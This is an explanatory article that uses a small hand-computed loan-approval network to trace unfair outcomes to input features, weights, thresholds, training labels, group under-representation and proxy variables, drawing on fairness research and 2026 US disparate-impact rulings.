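# Where bias enters a neural network: tracing biased outcomes to input features, weights and thresholds

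## How a small network decides, and the two meanings of "bias"

A neural network is a computer program that turns a list of numbers into a prediction by multiplying, adding and comparing. Lenders, employers and hospitals use such programs to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or extra care. Some of these systems treat one group worse than another. The cause is usually in numbers the program derived from past cases, rather than in a line of code that mentions the group, so finding it takes some arithmetic.

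Two people with the same income and the same record of repaying earlier debts apply for the same loan. The network approves the one who lives in the north of the city and refuses the one who lives in the south. Finding where in the network the refusal happened is a research problem when the network has billions of numbers, but anyone can do it with a pencil when there are only eleven.

### One decision, step by step

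The example network takes three inputs, or features. Income (x1) and repayment record (x2) each range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Postcode (x3) is 1 for the north and 0 for the south.

Two hidden neurons sit between the inputs and the result. They are called hidden only because their values are neither inputs nor the final output. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight for that input, and adds up the products. It adds a constant, the bias term, to this weighted sum, then applies a fixed formula, the activation function, to the total. The neuron passes on the result, which is called its activation. The hidden neurons here use a very common activation function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), where ReLU(a) equals a when a is positive and 0 otherwise.

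h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x3 − 1)

The weights in these two lines are all 1. Postcode has weight 0 in h1, and repayment record has weight 0 in h2, so those terms drop out. An output neuron combines the two activations:

z = 2h1 + 2h2 − 1.5

The sigmoid function then squeezes z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of exactly 0.5, and a larger z gives a higher score. The lender approves the loan if the score is at least 0.5. The network has eight weights and three bias terms, counting the two zeros, and they determine every decision it can produce.

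Both applicants have an income of 0.6 and a repayment record of 0.5. Running the network on two inputs that differ in one feature only, and comparing the results, is a twin comparison:

| Step | Northern applicant | Southern applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode x3 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 + x2 − 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| h1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x1 + x3 − 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| h2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| z | 1.2 + 1.2 − 1.5 = 0.9 | 1.2 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.3 |
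| Score | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Decision | approved | refused |

The two columns differ only in the postcode until the calculation reaches h2. There the southern applicant's total is −0.4, which ReLU turns into 0. h2 therefore contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for the northern applicant and nothing for the southern one, which accounts for the whole gap between 0.9 and −0.3.

The refusal happened at h2, but changing a number elsewhere could also have changed the outcome. If the lender had set the approval threshold at 0.4, the southern applicant's score of 0.43 would have been enough. Cutting the link from postcode to h2 would not have got her the loan at the original threshold. The neuron would then compute ReLU(0.6 − 1) = 0 for both applicants, so both would have a z of −0.3 and be refused.

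Income never exceeds 1, so for a southerner x1 − 1 is never positive and h2 is always 0. For a northerner the postcode cancels the bias term and h2 equals income, so the network counts a northerner's income twice. Wherever h1 is above 0, z is 4x1 + 2x2 − 2.5 in the north and 2x1 + 2x2 − 2.5 in the south. With a repayment record of 0.5, these weights mean that a northerner needs an income of 0.375 to get the loan and a southerner needs 0.75, though nobody wrote that difference down as a policy.

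### Bias, the bias term, and two kinds of threshold

The three bias terms are −0.5, −1 and −1.5, and they are the same for both applicants. A bias term shifts a neuron's total up or down, much as the intercept shifts a straight line on a graph, and has no moral meaning. Unfair bias, by contrast, is a systematic disadvantage for one group of people in a system's decisions or errors. It is a property of the whole system's behaviour, and no single number inside the network measures it.

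Setting all three bias terms to 0, as a student who hears that networks "contain biases" may well propose, widens the gap between the two applicants. The northern applicant's z becomes 2 × 1.1 + 2 × 1.6 = 5.4 and the southern applicant's becomes 2 × 1.1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the gap grows from 1.2 to 2.0. Both now get the loan, but only because z can no longer fall below 0 for anybody. The network approves every applicant, so it no longer helps the lender decide who should get a loan.

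The two meanings of "bias" are sometimes connected. Here, the bias term of −1 keeps h2 at 0 for every southerner, so it is one of the parts that together produce the disadvantage, as is the weight on postcode.

"Threshold" also has two meanings. A neuron threshold is the level that a neuron's weighted sum must pass before the neuron responds. For a ReLU neuron, it is minus the bias term, so it is 0.5 for h1 and 1 for h2. Training normally sets this threshold. The decision cutoff is the lowest score at which the system answers yes. People choose it, after training or separately from it, and can move it without changing any weights. In the example, the threshold of h1 and the decision cutoff are both 0.5 by coincidence, which makes them easy to confuse, but the threshold applies to income plus repayment record, while the cutoff applies to the final score.

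### How training sets the numbers

The example network's weights are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not learned through training. In a working system, the weights start out small and random, and a training program adjusts them using a collection of past cases. Each case has a label, which is the recorded outcome the network should predict. In this example, the label is 1 if the borrower repaid the loan and 0 if the loan went bad. A formula called the loss measures how far the score is from the label. For yes-or-no labels, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight and bias term, showing how much the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. The program moves every number a small step against its slope, then repeats this with the next case or batch of cases,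 often millions of times.

To follow one such step, suppose the southern applicant's file appears in the training data with the label 1. Her score of 0.426 gives a loss of −ln 0.426, about 0.85; the northern applicant with the same label would have a loss of 0.34. The slope of this loss with respect to z is the score minus the label, or −0.574. The slope for an output weight is that number times the activation the weight acts on, which gives −0.574 × 0.6 = −0.345 for the weight on h1 and −0.574 × 0 = 0 for the weight on h2. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on h1 goes from 2 to about 2.003 and the output bias term from −1.5 to about −1.494. The weights and bias term inside h1 increase slightly in the same way. On a second run, the southern applicant's score is 0.437.

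None of the parameters connected to h2 changed, because a ReLU neuron with an activation of 0 passes back a slope of 0. The procedure also never compared north with south. Training lowers the loss on whatever labels it receives, and the loss formula includes fairness only if someone adds it.

### From one pair of applicants to a group

The twin comparison shows that postcode changed one decision. Unfair bias concerns how a group is treated, and testing a single pair can easily fail to reveal it. Both applicants get the loan if their income and repayment record are each 0.9, and both are refused if their income is 0.2 and their repayment record is 0.5. Someone who tried only those two pairs would conclude that postcode makes no difference.

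The simplest group measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each side of the city, with incomes and repayment records spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, so that the two groups have the same finances overall. A southerner gets the loan when x1 + x2 is at least 1.25. On a square chart of income against repayment record, this condition covers a corner triangle of area 0.75²/2, or 0.281. A northerner gets the loan when 2x1 + x2 is at least 1.25, which covers 0.625 of the square. The lender would approve about 281 southerners and 625 northerners. Dividing the lower selection rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.45.

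The best-known test of whether a group's selection rate is too low comes from American hiring law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the federal ban on job discrimination. Under its guidelines (EEOC, 1978), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", while a rate above four-fifths generally does not. By this rule of thumb, 0.45 is well below the threshold of 0.8.

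The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and the EEOC attached exceptions in both directions. A larger gap may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. If a lender approves three of five northerners and two of five southerners, the ratio is 0.67, but one more southern approval would bring it to 1. A smaller gap may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 42%, the ratio is 0.84, which is above the 0.8 threshold, but 800 fewer people are selected from the second group, a difference that would almost never arise by chance.

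The ratio also depends on whether one counts selections or refusals. Selection rates of 98% and 90% give a ratio of 0.92, which passes easily, although the second group is refused five times as often. The ratio doesn't account for who would have repaid, which requires error rates for each group.

The rule's legal standing has weakened a good deal in 2026. The guidelines rest on disparate impact, the idea that a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because it falls more heavily on one group. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion dated 9 June, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unconstitutional, on the ground that they contemplate liability for unequal effects "without regard to an employer's likely intent", but noted that they were still in effect. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw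 Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal to rescind them has since gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that cover employment, so it was only ever an informal benchmark for loans. Credit has its own regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *12 CFR Part 1002*. On 22 April 2026 the bureau removed the "effects test" from it and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the change takes effect on 21 July and that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.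 A ratio of 0.45 at an American lender is therefore a much weaker basis for a federal complaint than it would have been a year earlier.

Comparing outcomes across groups is no weaker as a measurement, because it is a statistical method and not a legal theory, as the National Law Review points out. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one piece of evidence for inferring intentional discrimination. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that disparate-impact liability in hiring will outlast the guidelines.

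The student's question, "where did it happen?", also matters more in this climate because the Office of Legal Counsel wants plaintiffs to show that the particular practice they challenge caused the disparity. It traces that demand to a 1989 Supreme Court case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, in which the Court held that raw workforce statistics were not enough. The older guidelines, drafted in 1978, contain a milder version: if the whole selection process has an adverse impact, the employer should examine its components one by one. A "component" there means something like a test or an interview, not a hidden neuron, but the order of work is much the same in a network. One first finds the gap in outcomes, then looks for the part responsible.

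### Where unfair bias can get in

Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex or age, on which the law restricts unequal treatment or which people consider a wrong basis for it. Living in the north or south of the city is not a protected attribute, but the example becomes troubling when the two halves differ in, say, racial makeup, because postcode is then a proxy for race.

Unfair bias can enter through the past cases. If earlier loan officers turned down good southern applicants and the file records those refusals as correct, training will fit the weights to those refusals. If the sample contains very few southerners, the weights will mostly fit northerners. Bias can also enter through the choice of features. Without x3, h2 would have no direct way to separate the two halves of the city. Other routes are the thresholds inside the network, which determine whose inputs a neuron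 responds to, and the decision cutoff, which determines whose score is enough. These routes often combine. In the example, the southern applicant lost her 1.2 through the combination of a feature (postcode), a weight and a neuron threshold, and that loss could change the decision only if the cutoff fell between 0.43 and 0.71.

The example shows the logic, but real networks can be far larger, with billions of weights in many layers. Few of their neurons compute anything as easy to describe as "income, northerners only". Nobody can solve for the approval condition of such a network by hand, and the difference between twins may be spread over thousands of neurons that each contribute a little.

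## How training data puts bias into the weights

With few enough past cases, a reader can follow a habit of the old loan officers all the way into a trained weight.

### From ten old files to one weight

Ten people applied for loans, all with the same income and the same repayment record. Five lived in the north and five in the south. The officers approved 4 of the 5 northerners and 2 of the 5 southerners. A lender now trains a model on these files, with the officers' decision as the label: 1 for approved, 0 for refused. (The label in the earlier training step recorded whether a borrower repaid. This one records what somebody decided, and the difference will matter.)

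Income and repayment record are the same for everyone, so they cannot separate one applicant from another. The model needs only a bias term b and a weight w on postcode:

score = sigmoid(b + w × x3)

As in the earlier training step, the slope for a weight is

(score − label) × input

and the bias term counts as a weight whose input is always 1. Start with b and w at zero, so that every score is 0.5. Each approved applicant then contributes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and each refused one 0.5. Southerners drop out of the slope for w because their input is 0. The northerners add up to 4 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = −1.5, which is −0.15 when averaged over ten files. All ten count towards the slope for b, which averages −0.1. One step of size 1 against these slopes gives w = 0.15 and b = 0.1, and the scores are now 0.56 in the north and 0.52 in the south.

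Training goes on until both slopes are zero. The slope for w vanishes when the five northern scores add up to the four northern approvals, so a northerner's score must be 0.8. The slope for b then vanishes only if a southerner's score is 0.4. Undoing the sigmoid turns each score into the logarithm of its odds:

b + w = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln(4) = 1.39

b = ln(0.4/0.6) = ln(2/3) = −0.41

w = ln(4) − ln(2/3) = 1.79

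The odds of approval were 4 to 1 in the north and 2 to 3 in the south. The northern odds are six times the southern odds, and the weight w is the logarithm of six, 1.79. Training produced this weight only because it minimises the loss; no one wrote a rule that favours the north. With w held at 0, the model does best by scoring everybody 0.6, which gives an average loss of 0.673. Letting w rise to 1.79 lowers the loss to 0.587.

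Training would produce the same 1.79 whether the pattern came from prejudice among the officers, a good reason that the files don't record, or luck. The loss formula has no term for why a pattern exists. Luck is quite possible here, since if six approvals were given out at random among ten people, the north would get at least four of them 26% of the time.

In the example network, the postcode weight is part of h2, so its slope is also multiplied by the output weight of 2. For a northern applicant with a score of 0.71 and the label "approved", the slope is (0.71 − 1) × 2 × 1 = −0.58. Because the slope is negative, the next step raises the postcode weight.

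### Labels that record the wrong thing

Risser, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Identification and Mitigation of Machine Learning Algorithmic Biases*, have a compact way to write what happened in the ten files:

ℒ(Y | X, A) ≠ ℒ(Y | X)

Here ℒ is a probability distribution, Y is the label, X the features and A the group. The formula means that among people with the same features, the distribution of labels depends on the group. Among applicants with identical finances, the chance of approval is 0.6 overall but 0.8 for northerners. The inequality doesn't show whether the difference is deserved. When the labels are past human decisions and the difference is undeserved, it is usually called label bias.

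A university that wants to predict which applicants will do well might train a model using earlier students' grades as labels. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, point out that grades are affected by graders' prejudices and unequal access to study resources, so a gap in grades between two groups may not be a gap in what the students achieved. The model will fit the gap in grades whether or not the groups differed in achievement.

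An ordinary accuracy test won't detect this. If the lender checks the model against other files from the same officers, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 will look excellent. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) presents software for studying this problem. The software deliberately corrupts the training data and keeps a clean copy for testing. In one demonstration, a fairness repair seemed to work better and better on the corrupted data but hardly improved on the clean labels.

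A label can also be accurate and still be the wrong thing to predict. American health systems use commercial risk scores to help choose patients for programmes that give the very sick extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They found a problem in the label, which can occur in any model that fits labels, including a neural network, though this score was not one.

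Obermeyer and colleagues followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. A risk score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for a care programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, although race was not among the inputs. This gap arose because the developer had trained the score to predict the next year's medical costs. The score predicted costs with little racial bias: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, a difference the researchers link to barriers to getting care and to how doctors and patients interact. An accurate cost forecast therefore underestimates Black patients' illness, and more data of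 the same kind would have improved the forecast without correcting that underestimate.

To isolate the label, the researchers trained three new predictors in the same way and changed nothing except the outcome to predict:

| Label | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs that the top 3% account for |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
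| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

All three labels are defensible, and the choice among them can nearly double the Black share of patients above the threshold, but it doesn't close the gap. In a separate simulation on the original score, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the threshold were equally sick in both groups. The Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

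The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Replacing the cost label with an index of cost and health cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Groups with few examples

Suppose now that every label is right and the only trouble is numbers. The correct prediction is 0.8 for 90% of the people in the data and 0.4 for the other 10%, and the model has no feature that tells them apart, so it must give everybody one number c. Training minimises the average squared error:

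0.9 × (c − 0.8)² + 0.1 × (c − 0.4)²

The minimum is at c = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. The minority's error is 0.36, nine times the majority's 0.04, because the majority has nine times as many people.

The estimate for the minority is too high in this case. If 0.76 were a chance of repaying, the small group would get loans it could not afford. If the two groups' rates were swapped, it would be denied loans it deserved. Under-representation makes predictions worse for the small group, but the error can go in either direction. A feature that separates the groups removes this problem, since the model can then fit 0.8 and 0.4 separately. The small group's estimate would still be noisy, since 0.4 estimated from ten people has a standard error of about 0.15, against 0.015 from a thousand.

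Data collection can leave people out before training begins. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* describes a phone app that collected pothole reports for a city. Residents of poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to own a smartphone, so the app undercounted the potholes there.

The best-known case is face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The companies' training sets were not public, so it is an inference that the errors came from having too few darker-skinned faces in them. The inference is reasonable because the two public face collections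 that Buolamwini and Gebru checked were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned.

Those numbers are out of date. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the same three companies and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 22.5%. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* reports that IBM built a new dataset partly from Bollywood films, and that models trained on better data perform better on darker faces.

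In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested algorithms that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Algorithms developed in Asia did not have such a large gap between Asian and white faces. This fits the training-data explanation well, though the institute did not test the cause.

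### Outputs more skewed than the data

A model's decisions can also show a larger gap between groups than its training data does. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) gives the usual name for this, bias amplification. It can happen with just the ten loan files. The trained scores are 0.8 for northerners and 0.4 for southerners, equal to the old approval rates. With a decision cutoff of 0.5, the lender approves every northerner and no southerner, so approval rates of 80% and 40% become 100% and 0%. This is also the most accurate rule available, if accuracy means agreeing with the officers. It matches 7 of their 10 decisions, whereas approving everybody matches 6.

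*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao et al., 2017) measured how a system that labels photographs amplified a bias in its training data. The cook was a woman in 67% of the cooking pictures in the training data and in 84% of the system's answers. When a picture leaves some doubt about who is cooking, "woman" is more likely to be right, and a system that must give one answer chooses the more likely one nearly every time.

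Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, describe a related way that bias can arise without a cutoff effect. A model that underfits its data learns the strong patterns but misses the subtle ones, so it can predict good outcomes for a minority less often than they occur in the training data. They call this underestimation and test it on synthetic data.

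If the lender retrains on the new decisions, the data will show five approvals out of five in the north and none out of five in the south. The odds of approval are then infinite in the north and zero in the south, so w has no finite best value and every further step of training increases it. Using repayment as the label doesn't solve the problem, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay and so have no label. The data therefore leave out the southerners who would have repaid.

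The effects can spread beyond the system that made the decision. Kusner and Loftus (2020, reprinted by Stoyanovich and Wood in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*) sketch how a scholarship algorithm could influence who gets into law school. In their example, a single parent with a scholarship works fewer hours, studies more and earns better grades. They offer this as a chain to explore with causal models, not as a measured effect. Evidence on feedback is generally thinner than evidence on labels, because feedback takes years of decisions to observe.

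### Experiments that inject a known bias

Nobody knows how much unfair bias a real dataset already contains, so researchers add a known amount. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) took seven datasets and either removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data or flipped some of that group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged. They trained deep neural networks on the two medical image datasets. For the tables of personal data, they mainly report results from logistic regression, which is a single neuron with a sigmoid.

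Their main measure is the gap in true positive rates: of the people who really are positive, what share does the model find in each group? A gap of 0.10 means ten percentage points fewer in the disadvantaged group. These are averages over ten training runs:

| Task and disadvantaged group | Untouched | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women (neural network) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
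| Skin conditions, dark skin (neural network) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| High income, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| No reoffending, African Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Flipping a fifth of the positive labels for women harmed the X-ray network more than leaving women out of training. The result in the last row depends on how well the model could tell the groups apart. In the reoffending data, the other features predict race poorly, so the flipped labels lowered predictions for both groups and left the gap unchanged. The X-rays reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly, so the flipped labels harmed only the predictions for women.

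Ceccon and colleagues also conclude that when a fifth of the labels are flipped, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. The gap was smaller without the group in six of eight comparisons, but only one of those six differences was larger than its own standard deviation, so the general finding about labels is much better supported. This conclusion also doesn't overturn *Gender Shades*, because a network trained only on images of men's lungs can apparently do quite well on women's, which may not be true of faces.

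The effect of under-representation also depends on which people are missing from the data. Ceccon and colleagues removed people regardless of label, which leaves the mix of outcomes roughly as it was. Akpinar and colleagues deleted only positive examples from the minority. If the loan files lost one of the two approved southerners in this way, the record would show 1 approval out of 4, and the postcode weight would rise from 1.79 to ln(4) − ln(1/3) = 2.48. Both operations are called "under-representation", but the second partly resembles label bias because it lowers the group's recorded approval rate.

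Akpinar and colleagues then tried to repair the bias by training under a constraint of equal error rates for the two groups. In theory, this can recover the best possible rule. With 30,000 synthetic training examples, the trained model agreed with that rule on 98% of test cases. With 300 examples, and 90% of the minority's positives removed, it agreed on only about 64% of minority cases. When the groups truly differed in how often the outcome was positive, the repair missed the best rule even with plenty of data. A repair that works for one source of bias can fail for another, so it is useful to identify the source.

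### Is it only the data?

In June 2020 Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that machine-learning systems are biased when their data is biased. The argument that followed became so bitter that he announced he was leaving the site. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on the dispute, attributes the bitterness partly to people using "algorithm" and "bias" in different senses, and to their confusing where unfair bias is located with who is to blame for it. The paper argues that unfair bias can arise at several stages, including model building.

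Good evidence supports LeCun's position. When the health-score manufacturer changed the label but kept the same sample, inputs and training process, the measured disparity fell by 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that new fitting procedures are "not required". In the injection experiments, changing only the labels increased the gap from 0.01 to 0.48 for the same network design.

Training can also produce bias when every label is correct. Suppose two groups both repay 80% of their loans, but one makes up 90% of the files and the other 10%. The model has a separate weight for each group. Both weights start at zero, and training takes steps of size 1 on the average loss. After ten steps, the majority's score is 0.76 and the minority's is 0.57. Because the loss is averaged over all files, the slope for each weight is multiplied by that group's share of the files, which is 0.9 for the majority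 and 0.1 for the minority. The minority's weight therefore moves more slowly and needs about a hundred steps to get where the majority's was after ten. Given enough time, both scores reach 0.8. If the engineer stops after ten steps and the decision cutoff is 0.6, the lender refuses the whole minority.

Engineers usually stop training early to keep a network from memorising its training data. Hooker, in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, writes that the length of training can reduce accuracy for under-represented groups, as can differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) also reports that early stopping affects some parts of the data more than others. It does not always hurt the weaker group. In the ten loan files, stopping after one step leaves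 a gap of 0.04 between north and south instead of 0.40. Early stopping limits whatever the network learns slowly, which can be a minority's true pattern or the officers' prejudice.

The choice of loss also affects how error is divided between the groups. Minimising the average squared error gave the single prediction of 0.76, with errors of 0.04 for one group and 0.36 for the other. Minimising the error of the worst-off group instead gives a prediction of 0.6 and an error of 0.2 for both groups, but raises the average squared error from 0.0144 to 0.04. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* reproduces a synthetic example in which a worst-group loss similarly evens out the error rates and keeps the overall error reasonably low.

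Choosing one model from several candidates can also affect bias. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that many models trained on the same data often had a spread of about 20% between the highest and lowest disparate impact, with little change in accuracy. The largest exception was random forests on US mortgage data, where choosing the least disparate model reduced accuracy by about 5%. *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (Forde, 2021) reports that, for a deep network used on medical images, the metric used to compare candidates can itself bias the choice.

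Biased data explains some biased outcomes, and training choices explain others. No stopping rule or model size would have fixed the health score, because even a perfect forecast of cost was a poor measure of illness. When the labels are sound and one group is small or hard to predict, the loss function and the length of training determine which group gets more of the errors. Much of the evidence for this effect of training choices comes from synthetic data, and the size of the effect in working systems is less certain than its existence.

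### Tracing one decision to training examples

To test which training files are responsible for a southerner's refusal, we can remove a file, retrain the model and see whether her score changes. In the ten-file model her score is 0.4. If we remove the file of one of the three refused southerners, the southern record becomes 2 approvals out of 4 and her score rises to 0.5, so she gets the loan at a cutoff of 0.5. Removing a northerner's file, whether approved or refused, does not change her score.

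Retraining once for every file is out of the question when there are millions. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an old statistical shortcut to neural networks. For a training example z and a decision t, the influence is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) lists the slopes of the loss on training example z, one for each weight and bias term, at their trained values. H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how steeply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse, H⁻¹, converts the slopes into a movement of the weights, which is long in directions where the average loss rises slowly and short where it rises steeply. ∇L(t)ᵀ converts that movement into a change in the loss on t, the decision in question. The minus sign is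 there because training moves the weights against the slope. The result, I, is the change in the loss on t per unit of extra weight given to z in the training loss, so removing z from a set of n examples changes the loss on t by about −I/n.

Only the direction that moves the southern score matters for the southerner. Let z be a refused southerner and let t be the woman with the label she hopes for, 1. Then ∇L(z) = 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 and ∇L(t) = 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Half the files are southern, so H = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. The influence is −(−0.6) × 0.4/0.12 = 2.0, so removing z should lower her loss by 2.0/10 = 0.20. Retraining without z lowers it by 0.22, which is close to the estimate. However, the approximation puts her new score at 0.48 instead of the true 0.50, so it gets the decision wrong even though it correctly ranks z as important.

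The formula is less reliable for deep networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but training a deep network usually stops short of one, at a point where the loss is almost flat in many directions. H⁻¹ is then very large or undefined without a correction, and the estimate depends on the correction used. The number of entries in H is also the square of the number of weights, so methods for large networks approximate it. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that estimates for deeper networks were often poor. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom write that existing estimates for large models still often correlate only weakly with the results of retraining. Their method follows each example's effect through the entire training run and is much more accurate for one fixed run, but runs that differ only in their random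 start can produce different results.

Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, return to retraining but try to limit it. They ask whether changing a few suspect labels would have changed one person's outcome. In the loan files it would, since changing one southern refusal to an approval makes her score 0.6. Testing every combination is infeasible because there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 labels out of 10,000. They therefore rank the training examples by two rough measures: how much each label would affect the prediction if the model were a simple linear regression, and how far the example activates the same neurons as the person in question. The two applicants from the first section share h1 and differ on h2, so their similarity is one half by the simplest version of the second measure. The method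 then flips the top-ranked labels, retrains the model and checks whether the person's outcome changes.

On three small datasets, Kim and colleagues could check their answers by changing each eligible label in turn. Changing one label was enough to reverse the prediction for 65 of 313 people, and the ranking identified 61 of them. On four larger datasets, using the ranking to change at most 0.1% of the labels reversed the prediction for 9 to 22% of the people tested, compared with 2.5 to 7.5% when the labels were chosen at random or from the most similar-looking examples. Such a reversal is evidence that a decision depends on a few labels. Determining whether those labels were unfair requires the old case files or the people who decided the cases.

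The researchers had also planned to compare influence functions but dropped them because they took too long to run. On one small dataset of students, four versions took between just under 1 hour and about 70 hours per person, while the flip-and-retrain search took about four seconds. An auditor with a single disputed case could wait an hour or two, so the running time is a bigger obstacle to screening thousands of people than to examining one. These times don't show how accurate influence functions would have been.

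All these methods start from a finished model and work backwards. For anyone who wants to repair a dataset, it is more useful to predict how changes to the data will affect the model. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for a science of training dynamics, finds that the field still relies on trial and error, because practitioners can measure a skew after training and reweight or resample the data but cannot work out in advance which changes would produce the model they want.

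## How input features carry group membership

Deleting the column that records race or sex, the repair most people propose first, can achieve little. The example network never had such a column, yet its approval rates can still differ by group. Suppose the city has two groups of equal size, A and B, and that 80% of group A but only 20% of group B live in the north. Everyone has the twins' finances, an income of 0.6 and a repayment record of 0.5, so every northerner gets the loan and no southerner does. The lender approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, so the ratio of B's approval rate to A's is 0.25.

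As long as the network treats neighbours with the same finances alike, and finances don't differ between the groups, the gap follows from one multiplication:

gap between groups = (A's northern share − B's northern share) × (northern selection rate − southern selection rate)

Here that is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. With incomes and repayment records spread evenly, as in the earlier population of 2,000 applicants, the approval rates were 0.625 in the north and 0.281 in the south, a difference of 0.344. The gap between the groups' approval rates is therefore 0.6 × 0.344 = 0.206, with 55.6% of group A and 35% of group B approved. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.63, which is closer to 1 than the south-to-north ratio of 0.45 because a fifth of each group lives in the half of the city where most of the other group lives.

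Barocas and Selbst, quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), call this a redundant encoding because other data already contain the removed information.

### Weak proxies add up

Suppose the lender now deletes postcode as well. The file still holds dozens of yes-or-no features, such as whether the applicant has a phone contract or owns a car. Say each one is true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Guessing someone's group from one such feature would be right 60% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin.

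If the features are independent within each group, every "yes" multiplies the odds of belonging to A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every "no" divides them by 1.5. Five yeses give odds of 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, so the applicant belongs to A with a probability of 88%. Most people have a mixture of answers, and guessing by the majority of them gives these results:

| Number of features | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
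| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

A single neuron can do this. If it has a weight of 0.81 on each feature and a bias term of −0.405 times the number of features, its total is the logarithm of the odds of belonging to A. Training pushes the weights in this direction whenever group membership helps predict the labels, even though it isn't designed to. Real features, such as rent and house prices, carry overlapping information, so more of them are needed to reach the same accuracy.

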